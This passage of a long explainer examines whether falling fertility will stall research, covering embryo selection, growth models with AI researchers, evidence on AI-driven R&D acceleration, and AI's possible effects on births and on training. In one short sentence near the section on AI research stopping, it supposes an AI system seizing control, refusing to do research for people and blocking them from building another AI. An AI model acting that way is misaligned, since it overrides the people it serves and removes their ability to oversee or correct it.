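Doctors' organisations oppose the commercial services. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that screening embryos with polygenic scores is not ready for clinical practice, even for disease. Its ethics committee separately advises against any use for nonmedical traits. ASRM's European counterpart, ESHRE, supports the view that clinical use is unproven and unethical. These opinions influence doctors but are not laws. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, describes scientists as divided.

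In a survey of American adults, nearly three quarters approved of screening embryos for disease, but only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease, according to Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*. Shulman and Bostrom note, however, that IVF itself was about as unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which approval rose sharply.

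If embryo selection does spread, it may spread unequally. D'Agostino writes in *Optimized Offspring* (2026) that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Governments could reduce the inequality by paying for selection, as some already pay for IVF.

Public funding would not remove the pressure on parents, and might add to it. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that embryo screening companies push parents to help their children compete from the start of life. A couple might dislike selection but use it because their child will apply to the same universities as everyone else's. This pressure is a serious problem for selection as a remedy for stagnation, because ordinary selection makes up for falling births only if nearly everyone uses it.

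The pressure could also reduce births. Parents in East Asia already have fewer children partly because they compete so hard over education, and selection would add another expense before the child was born. Lab-made eggs might have the opposite effect by letting women have children later in life. We can only guess at this point which effect would be larger.

### Ancestry and health

The studies behind these scores mostly cover people of European ancestry, and the scores predict less well in other populations. Among American children, the commercial score described above was about 60 percent as strong for those of East Asian descent as for those of European descent, though the sample was small. At that rate, a 5-point gain would shrink to 3 points. East Asia has some of the lowest fertility in the world, so selection currently works less well where the shortage of young people is most severe.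 Larger genetic studies in Asia and Africa could close much of the gap.

Selecting for one trait also changes others. Karavani and colleagues note that the variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but a higher risk of autism and anorexia. In the newer American data, however, children with higher scores had, if anything, slightly fewer autistic traits. Parents can also rank embryos by a combination of intelligence and health, but they would then gain less on intelligence, because the embryo with the best combination often doesn't have the highest predicted IQ.

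### Whether research lacks people with high test scores

The calculation for people above 145 assumes that more of them would produce more research. Some evidence supports this. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by Bostrom, cites a finding by Robertson and colleagues that differences in ability predict later careers even among students in the top 1 percent for mathematics.

One reason for doubt, mentioned in the same summary, is that research productivity fell while IQ scores were rising. Scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, or 5 points in less than 20 years, without any selection. The rise may partly reflect familiarity with the kind of problem on the tests, and research productivity might have fallen even faster without it. Still, it is hard to argue that another 5 points would transform research when several earlier gains of that size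 did not.

Many people who could do research choose medicine, law or finance instead. A country that wants more scientists could pay them better or fund more research posts, which would work sooner than embryo selection and wouldn't require anyone to undergo IVF. Selection becomes more useful once a country has drawn on most of its existing talent.

In Charles Jones's model, even a large increase in the number of able researchers would only delay the end of growth if the population kept shrinking.

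### The delay before selected children do research

A child born from a selected embryo needs 25 to 30 years to grow up and train as a researcher. The first baby selected as an embryo using scores for several traits was born in 2020, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, and would start a research career around 2050. Repeated selection in the laboratory can speed up the generations of embryos, but the resulting child would still need as long to grow up and train.

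The whole research workforce would take even longer to change. Even if every child born from 2035 onwards benefited from selection, which is far more optimistic than the present market suggests, the first of them would begin research in the early 2060s. Researchers born earlier would outnumber them until about 2080. By then, the population would have been shrinking for almost 25 years, if Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right about when it will peak.

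## How AI could replace the missing researchers

Children born from selected embryos would take decades to become researchers, but a company that has trained an AI system can run thousands of copies as soon as it has the chips. Jones (2025) says in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, that the world might have billions of virtual research assistants. If they could do everything human researchers do, progress would no longer depend on births.

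### Adding AI to the idea production function

In the idea production function, research effort has so far meant the number of human researchers, N. With AI, it becomes N + M:

growth of A = α × (N + M)^λ × A^(−β)

M is the number of human researchers needed to do the same work as the AI systems. It rises when companies run more chips or when each chip does more research.

Total research effort must still grow β ÷ λ times as fast as technology. With a β of 3 and a λ of 1, technology grows by 1 percent a year only if effort grows by 3 percent. If the number of human researchers falls by 1 percent a year and AI does half of all research, AI effort has to grow by 7 percent a year. Once AI does nearly all research, its effort has to grow by only about 3 percent a year.

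Suppose there are 1,000 human researchers, and AI systems together do as much work as one additional researcher. The number of humans falls by 1 percent a year, the work AI does doubles every year, and technology initially grows by 1 percent a year.

| Year | Human researchers | AI effort | Growth of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 951 | 32 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 904 | 1,024 | 1.5% |
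| 15 | 860 | 32,768 | 12% |
| 20 | 818 | 1,048,576 | 22% |

For the first few years, AI makes almost no difference. It overtakes human researchers in year 10, and from then on the decline in their numbers hardly matters. Starting with a tenth as much AI would delay this timeline by only about three years.

AI research effort could not double every year forever, because chips and electricity are limited. If it stopped growing after year 20, technological growth would slow as it does with a constant population, falling below 1 percent a year after about 30 more years and to 0.3 percent after a century. But technology would by then be about 15 times its starting level, whereas in Jones's example without AI it never doubles.

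Yearly doubling is a reasonable assumption by recent standards. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that, on tasks AI can already do, the same chips accomplish about 2.5 times as much each year as they did the year before. He compares these gains to growth in the population of AI researchers.

However, the laboratories achieved those gains while their staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, a rate that cannot last even in a growing population. Tadepalli therefore asks whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He estimates that each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. A figure above two is enough for progress to accelerate, provided AI also learns to do new research tasks fast enough. The estimate is so close to two that progress accelerates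 in only 49 percent of his simulations.

Avoiding stagnation is easier than reaching the threshold. If AI's efficiency gains fell short of it, AI progress would slow but continue, and companies could still add chips.

### How the slowest step limits research

The example assumes that AI can do all of a researcher's work. Suppose instead that a new drug takes ten years to develop, of which researchers spend four on analysis and six waiting to see how patients respond. An AI that did the analysis instantly would cut the time to six years, and adding more AIs would not cut it further.

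Economists describe such cases with a formula for imperfect substitutes. In Tadepalli's version, AI can do a share *a* of research tasks, and only people can do the rest:

research effort = [a^(1/σ) × M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)^(1/σ) × N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. The formula is easiest to use when σ is 1/2:

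1 ÷ research effort = a² ÷ M + (1−a)² ÷ N

In year 20 of the example, there are 818 human researchers and AI effort equal to that of more than a million. Total effort equals that of only about 3,300 researchers if AI can do half of all research tasks, and about 77,000 if it can do 90 percent.

Even with unlimited AI, research effort cannot exceed a ceiling:

highest possible effort = N × (1−a)^(−1/(1−σ))

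This ceiling is a multiple of the number of human researchers, so it matters a great deal when the population is shrinking. If *a* stops rising, the ceiling falls by 1 percent a year, as the number of researchers does, and growth eventually ends as it does without AI. The table shows where income would level off in Jones's example (β = 3, λ = 1) if AI effort became unlimited today and σ were 1/2.

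| Share of research tasks AI can do | Highest possible effort, relative to humans alone | Final income, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 100 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 31 |

The results depend heavily on σ. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, AI that did 90 percent of them would raise effort only tenfold, and income would level off at 3.1 times today's.

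For growth to continue, AI must keep taking over tasks that only people could do before. With σ at 1/2 and the number of human researchers falling by 1 percent a year, the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink by about 2 percent a year to sustain 1 percent growth, halving roughly every 35 years.

Past automation was nearly that fast. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that people did 67 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 19 percent in 2023, a decline of about 1.7 percent a year. If research tasks followed the same path, technology could keep growing by about 0.8 percent a year while the population shrank. The estimate is rough, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. Research may also be harder to automate than other work.

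### Weak links in the wider economy

Charles Jones uses the same reasoning to argue that AI will raise growth slowly. He calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links." In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive.

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines did some tasks without limit:

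output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here *s* is the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent, so with σ at 1/2, unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. They estimate that mental work AI might do accounts for a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, unlimited amounts of that work would raise GDP by less than 20 percent, but with σ at 3/4, GDP would more than triple.

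They also simulate growth when machines help to produce ideas as well as goods. If automation continues as in the past, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income then becomes infinite before 2060, which mainly shows that the equations no longer describe a real economy. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, about 0.5 percent a year.

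These simulations assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year. If it shrank instead, and some tasks always needed people, output and research budgets would eventually shrink too. Under the same equations, even the last half percent of growth would fade.

Others expect weak links to matter less. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he expects automation sooner than Jones does. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Davidson and colleagues find growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

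Computing power for experiments may be another weak link. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI firms to estimate how easily more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Their estimates range from not at all to quite easily, depending on how they measure it. Tadepalli's calculation leaves this limit out.

### What research AI can do in late 2026

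METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on mostly software tasks and finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to the METR figures that Tadepalli uses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

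METR's trend is more reliable than the individual task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but that systematic errors in the human times could shift the task lengths by more than a factor of two in either direction. Real work is also messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

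AI has made its most striking discoveries in mathematics, where computers can check proofs without waiting for experiments. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their combined hours roughly equal what 440 people work in a year. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen.

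Other sciences need experiments, and AI has become good at designing those too, at least when they run on computers. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight problems in AI research. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt with less than half the computing power and at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The margin of error is wide, with the model between 1.15 and 4.4 times as efficient in its use of computing power. Since December 2025 this efficiency has doubled about every three months, but the models' final scores have improved no faster than before.

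Sherburn gave the models their research problems, and AI seems worse at choosing its own. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would match them 50 percent of the time, and other researchers an estimated 77 percent.

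Choosing questions could therefore be one of the last steps that limits the pace of research. If so, a few people with good judgement might direct a great deal of AI research, but the number of such people would still limit the total.

### How much AI speeds up an AI laboratory

Anthropic estimates that its AI model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure was below 1 percent in February.

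*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home, reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, and Claude then judged how automated each one was. It rated none as fully automated. Claude was rating its own contribution, so outside evidence is more valuable.

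METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI probably accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Depending on the analysis, progress is 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Readers can't fully check these results because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

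In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the doubling to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. Better models come from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't change, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also makes ideas harder to find sooner, so she arrives at about ten times. The figure is very uncertain, but it shows how much extra research labour a laboratory may need to double its progress when it can't run more experiments.

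### Why productivity has barely changed

These gains have not yet clearly reached the rest of the economy. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large." He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, but this increase comes from construction and equipment and would have happened even if the AI did not help research.

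AI laboratories can make rapid progress while productivity barely changes. A proof about fluid flow does not raise anyone's output until an engineer finds a use for it. In his San Francisco talk, Jones notes that electricity and computers took decades to affect the economy because firms had to reorganise around them. He also points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Growth would have slowed without such inventions, so AI might only maintain that pace for another 50 years, which would still prevent stagnation during that time.

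### If slow adoption holds growth back

The Economic Innovation Group doubts that millions of AI researchers would automatically raise growth. Fort and colleagues argue that ideas are no harder to find than before, but now produce less growth. If they are right, AI would increase the supply of ideas, but a shortage of ideas isn't what slowed growth. More researchers, human or AI, would not help a small manufacturer that can't learn its leading competitor's methods, or a new firm that regulation keeps out of the market.

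This objection also weakens the case that falling fertility will stop progress. If a shortage of new ideas isn't what limits growth, losing researchers does less harm, at least for now. Once firms have caught up with the best available technology, they will need new ideas, and AI could supply them if there are too few researchers.

AI can also help firms adopt ideas. A reader of the Economic Innovation Group's article points out that all of one AI's knowledge can be copied to another in seconds, because it is stored as numbers. A factory that can't hire an expert in a new process could use an AI system trained in it, and so could thousands of others on the same day. For an ageing economy with few young workers and new firms, this help with adopting ideas could matter as much as research.

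AI would do less to remove barriers that people have a reason to keep. A company with a valuable trade secret won't share it merely because sharing has become easy, and a licensing board can refuse an AI just as it can refuse a human. Slow adoption would therefore probably delay any rise in living standards from AI research by decades, but it is unlikely to prevent one forever.

### What would happen if AI research stopped

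Technological progress would nearly stop if a world that relied on AI for its research lost it. Suppose AI stopped working after year 20 in the example with 1,000 researchers. Technology would be at 3.6 times its starting level, compared with 1.2 times if AI had never existed. But growth would drop at once from 22 percent a year to about 0.02 percent, because the remaining ideas would be much harder to find and only 818 people would be looking for them. If the number of researchers kept shrinking, technology would rise by less than 2 percent more, however long humanity survived.

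The fall would be less steep if AI had done only part of the research, because it would have used up fewer of the ideas that humans could find. It could be steeper if people had stopped training as researchers because AI did the work better.

Governments might restrict AI because they consider it dangerous. If they allowed existing systems but no better ones, AI would keep doing research, and growth would fade slowly. If they banned the use of AI for research altogether, the shortage of human researchers would return immediately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that its figures would probably change if one happened.

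Judging from US history, even a milder restriction could slow growth substantially. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which American firms stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950 but kept improving the machines already in use. Their main estimate is that 87 percent of later growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would have been lost. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is still 57 percent.

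An accident or attack could also stop AI research. Chips wear out, so if a war or disaster destroyed the few factories able to make the best ones, the AI systems that need them would gradually shut down. Many laboratories might also use copies of the same model, so one serious flaw could affect them all at once, while human researchers are unlikely to all make the same mistake at the same time. Jones warns that weak links make such damage worse, because losing one essential part can disable everything that depends on it.

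People could repeal a ban or rebuild the factories after an accident. But if an AI system took control, it could refuse to do research for people and stop them from building another AI that would.

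## How AI could lower fertility and human research effort

AI could take over much of research and leave people less able to do it themselves. Young people may have fewer children if AI makes their jobs less secure, or if they turn to AI companions instead of partners. A smaller share of those children might then train as researchers, because AI would already be doing much of the work.

Nobody has yet measured AI's effect on births. In *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, the Princeton economist Alícia Adserà (2025) argues that AI could affect births through jobs, reproductive medicine, the algorithms that match people on dating sites, and the information that shapes what people think about parenthood. She mainly asks whether AI will widen the gaps between social groups, and the same channel could raise births in one group while lowering them in another. The best evidence on most of these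 channels comes from earlier technologies.

Even a small effect would matter if it lasted. If fertility were permanently 5 percent lower, the population a century later would be about 16 percent smaller than otherwise, because the loss compounds with every generation.

### Jobs and the timing of families

Unemployment and temporary contracts tend to lower fertility, according to the studies Adserà cites. So far AI seems to have affected mainly workers at the age when people start thinking about having children. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks millions of American workers using records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while it grew by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the most exposed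 occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. There is no such gap among experienced workers.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* similarly attributes the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce.

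Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of it appeared before ChatGPT's release, and the gap shrinks when they adjust for education. It is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

A graduate who can't find a first job may stay at university longer and put off having children. Such delays lower yearly births for a time, but most women may eventually have as many children as they would have had otherwise. Women whose fertile years end first will have fewer.

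The effect also depends on whether men or women lose more work. Industrial robots mostly replaced men. Anelli and colleagues, whose work Adserà cites, found that American men in areas with more robots became less attractive as husbands and more children were born outside marriage. Overall fertility did not change, so the best evidence on automation and families does not show that automation reduces births.

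Daniel Hess, a campaigner for higher birth rates, argues in the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* that AI could lower fertility if it hurts men more than women, because higher pay for men tends to go with more children. Payroll data so far suggest that it is hurting women more. GPA's *New payroll data shows Gen Z women losing job market ground* reports that 43.8 percent of the young women in the ADP sample work in the group of occupations most exposed to AI, and that their employment has grown more slowly than young men's. Lower pay for women would reduce the income they give up by having a child, but it would also leave many couples unable to afford one. Adserà adds that AI makes some jobs women often hold, such as those in care and education, more productive. It isn't clear which effect will be largest.

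### What smartphones did to births

AI could also reduce births by making entertainment more absorbing, so that people spend less time with each other. The closest causal evidence comes from the first iPhones.

From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network, which did not reach every county. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) compares 914 counties where the network covered more than 90 percent of people with 1,399 where it covered less than 10 percent. If the iPhone reduced births, births should have fallen more in the high-coverage counties from 2008 onwards.

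The covered counties were much more urban than the uncovered ones, so Myers and Hooper reweight the uncovered counties in two ways. One gives more weight to those that resemble the covered counties in ethnic mix, urban population and voting. The other gives more weight to those whose birth rates had followed a similar path before the iPhone.

| Mother's age | Change in births, matched on county characteristics | Change in births, matched on earlier birth trends |
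|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% (could be chance) | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% (could be chance) | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4% (could be chance) | −2.5% |

Extrapolated nationwide, these estimates imply that the iPhone accounted for 33 to 52 percent of the fall in the American birth rate between 2007 and 2011.

Myers and Hooper also tested counties covered by Verizon and Sprint, which did not yet sell the iPhone. Births to women under 25 did not drop unusually there in 2008 and 2009. Both companies began selling Android phones in late 2009, and births to teenagers in those counties did drop in 2011, about when an effect from those phones should have appeared.

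The demographer Jenn Dowd, in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, is not convinced that the phone lowered births. AT&T built its network where customers were richer and more numerous, and the housing crash of those years hit cities especially hard. If the recession lowered births more in those places, the difference would look like an effect of the phone. Matching can't fully solve this because few uncovered counties resemble the covered ones. After the first kind of matching, the comparison group provides only as much information as 77 counties would. Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts foreclosures, which the phone should not cause.

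The effect also looks large for a phone that few people had. In May 2011, about 12 percent of women and 13 percent of men aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone. If people paired up at random, iPhones would have had to cut births by 14 to 37 percent among couples with at least one owner. Myers and Hooper reply that phones can also affect people who don't own one, since they too miss out when a party doesn't take place. But Instagram launched only four months before AT&T's monopoly ended, and the early phones were slow. The study also finds no effect among Black women, which Myers and Hooper can't readily explain.

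The births data end in 2011, so they can't show whether women who had fewer babies at 20 later had more at 30. The drop was steepest among teenagers, and a woman who avoids a birth at 18 may still have as many children as she otherwise would have.

Smartphones probably did lower births among young Americans somewhat, but the figure of 33 to 52 percent is much too uncertain to apply to AI. There is better evidence that screens replace time with other people. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks spent more time with friends and family. Americans aged 15 to 19 spent 141 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 43 in 2024, though many other things changed in those years.

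### AI companions in place of partners

A companion app could compete with a partner more directly than a video feed does, because it gives affectionate replies. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (the sample size is from *Исследование*, 2026, in the Russian newspaper Век). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. About 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, users rated their AI companionship medium more often than high or low.

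Other surveys give different figures, probably because they count different things. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five British people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models. Someone who tried a companion once and someone who talks to one every night may both count as users.

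None of this shows that AI companions reduce births. Most of the people in Gallup's survey would not have had children for years anyway. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers can't tell whether companions made them lonely or lonely people sought out companions. A shy person might practise on a chatbot and then find it easier to ask someone out. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare relationships and births among similar people with and without access to companion apps, for example in two neighbouring countries where only one restricts them.

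The effect could still become substantial. If a third of people used companions, and a tenth of those users stayed childless instead of having an average number of children, births would fall by about 3 percent. Future companions will also be better than today's, which people rate as mediocre. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports that almost half of young adults in six large economies expect AI romance to make people happier within a decade.

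AI also helps people find human partners. Online platforms have been the most common way for American couples to meet since 2013, and their algorithms determine which users see each other. In Germany, highly educated women who looked for partners online were more likely to marry than those who looked offline, according to research by Potarca that Adserà cites. But people with little education or unstable work may have fewer potential partners when platforms match similar people. Adserà also expects personalised feeds to influence when people think they should have children and what they think it costs, though she says researchers know little yet about how this affects births.

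### How AI could raise births

Raising children takes a lot of time, and machines could free up some of it for parents. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain how much unpaid domestic work machines could take over within ten years. The average answer was 39 percent, with 44 percent for housework but only 28 percent for care. These are guesses by people who work on AI, and Hess points out that no robot can yet replace a babysitter.

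More flexible work might help sooner. Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026), in *Work from Home and Fertility*, surveyed people in 38 countries. People had 0.32 more children when both partners worked from home at least one day a week than when neither did. Couples who want children may choose such jobs, so Davis and colleagues also looked at American occupations in which remote work became more common after the pandemic. If those results are causal, remote work led to 68,000 extra American births in 2024, or about 2 percent of the total. AI could make more jobs remote, but it could also take over the jobs that people can do on a computer. Adserà cites evidence that workers whose jobs AI complements may work longer hours, partly because AI monitors them.

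Better fertility treatment would help some couples who start late. AI already helps clinics time hormone treatment and choose eggs, sperm and embryos. As long as treatment is expensive, the gain will go mostly to richer couples, and better treatment would not help people who never find a partner.

Higher income could matter more than any of these. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models an economy in which firms use AI alongside workers and ordinary machines, and parents divide their time between work and children. A family's income is:

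income = wage × (1 − time per child × number of children) + share of profits

Suppose a full-time wage is 100 and each child takes 15 percent of the parents' time, so a child costs 15 in lost pay. If AI raises the wage to 110, the family is richer, but a child now costs 16.5. In Yango's model, the higher income affects births slightly more than the higher cost does, so AI raises births modestly. If machines also took over 28 percent of the care, a child would cost about 12.

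The result reverses if AI replaces workers too easily, because wages then fall. Yango puts the turning point well above the usual estimates of how easily AI replaces labour, but those estimates describe technology that could do far less than AI may soon do. The model also gives firms' profits to working-age households, whereas in reality older and richer people own most shares. Over the past two centuries, fertility has mostly fallen as incomes rose, so there is little reason to be confident that more income would raise it this time.

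The evidence doesn't establish whether AI will raise or lower births. Most estimates for comparable changes are a rise or fall of a few percent, which is small next to the decline already under way.

### Fewer people learning to do research

AI could reduce the number of researchers much sooner than it reduces the population. Students and junior staff have traditionally learned research by doing its simpler parts, such as cleaning data, writing code and checking references. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI most easily replaces knowledge that people can write down and tasks that someone can check, which describes much of this work. AI is less able to replace judgement that comes from experience, but people acquire that judgement in junior posts.

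The loss would be easy to overlook at first. Suppose a field takes on 100 new researchers a year and each works for 34 years, so it has 3,400 researchers. If it starts taking on only 80 a year, it will have lost just 6 percent of its researchers after ten years, and AI will probably have raised its output. The loss will reach the full 20 percent only after 34 years.

People may also learn less from their training when they use AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with mathematics on nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without one, but did 17 percent worse on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided almost all of this harm, so the harm depends on how people use AI.

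Experts who use AI can lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before the centres introduced it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

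Some people may decide not to train as researchers at all. In Benjamin Jones's model of the burden of knowledge, larger rewards justify longer study, so smaller rewards would justify less. A student who expects machines to prove the important theorems may not want to spend eight years learning to prove them. Chess gives some reason for hope, since millions of people still play it although computers have beaten the best humans since the 1990s. But the comparison is limited because most researchers need someone to pay for their results, not just an opponent or an audience.

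Those who do become researchers may work on a narrower range of questions. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) examined 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but as a group they covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower, and papers that built on their work engaged with one another 22 percent less. AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it concentrate on the same well-studied areas.

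A 5 percent narrowing is modest, and much of the data predates chatbots. Scientists who choose to use AI may also differ from those who don't. The narrowing would do more harm if people stopped opening new fields, since AI still seems worse at choosing questions than at answering them.

### When AI would cause stagnation

AI slows progress only if it adds less research than it takes away. Suppose that without AI there would be 1,000 human researchers, and that AI leads 300 of them to do something else or never train. Total effort rises to the equivalent of 1,700 researchers if AI does the work of 1,000, but falls to 900 if it does the work of only 200. If AI does the work of 1,000 for a few decades and then stops, 700 researchers remain, and they face harder problems than their predecessors did.

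AI might be good enough to replace human companions and junior office workers but still fail at the steps that limit research progress. This is hard to believe of mathematics, where AI has now proved major theorems, but more plausible in fields that depend on slow experiments.

Restrictions on AI could have the same result. A government that feared powerful AI might ban its use in research but still allow AI companions, entertainment and office software. Those uses might lower births or discourage training, and there would be no research AI to make up for it. A ban on all advanced AI would also rule out research AI, but it would avoid those harms.

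If a war destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, AI companions and AI systems that do research would eventually disappear. Any downward pressure the companions put on births would end, but that would not replace the people who were never born or the skills that nobody learned.

Even if no one forbids research, companies could use AI for other purposes. A firm receives only part of the value of the research it pays for, but it can charge every user of a companion app each month. If chips are scarce, their owners may use them for entertainment even when research would be worth more to society. Governments might also reserve them for weapons. Public funding for research done by AI would counter this, much as it does for human research today.

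The damage from any of these would depend on how long people had relied on AI. If it failed after ten years, about 70 percent of the researchers who had trained without it would still be working. After 34 years, nearly all of them would have retired. Universities could limit the harm by continuing to train some people to work without AI, as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. Missing births would take longest to make up for, because a child born after the failure would not begin research for about thirty years.

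## How likely such a stagnation is and how long it would last

In 2022 the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill put the chance of stagnation this century at 35 percent, while the forecaster Eli Lifland put it at 5 percent. They disagreed mainly about AI, which has since advanced so fast that Lifland's figure now looks much more accurate.

### What the estimates measure

The *End Notes* to MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* give his probabilities for four courses the world could take by 2100.

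| Course of the world economy | MacAskill's chance |
|---|---|
| Growth slows, tending towards stagnation | 35% |
| Growth speeds up, perhaps because of AI | 30% |
| Growth continues at 2 to 4 percent a year | 25% |
| A catastrophe kills billions of people | 10% |

MacAskill stressed how uncertain these figures were, and expected to disagree with several of them by the time the book came out.

Stagnation in MacAskill's sense is milder than a long halt in technological progress, because he defines it by world GDP, whose growth slows when the population shrinks even if technology keeps improving. In Charles Jones's model, growth does not come close to halting until the late twenty-second century, so a world that fits MacAskill's description in 2100 might still be progressing slowly. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, similarly expects living standards to eventually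 grow more slowly while the best technology still improves.

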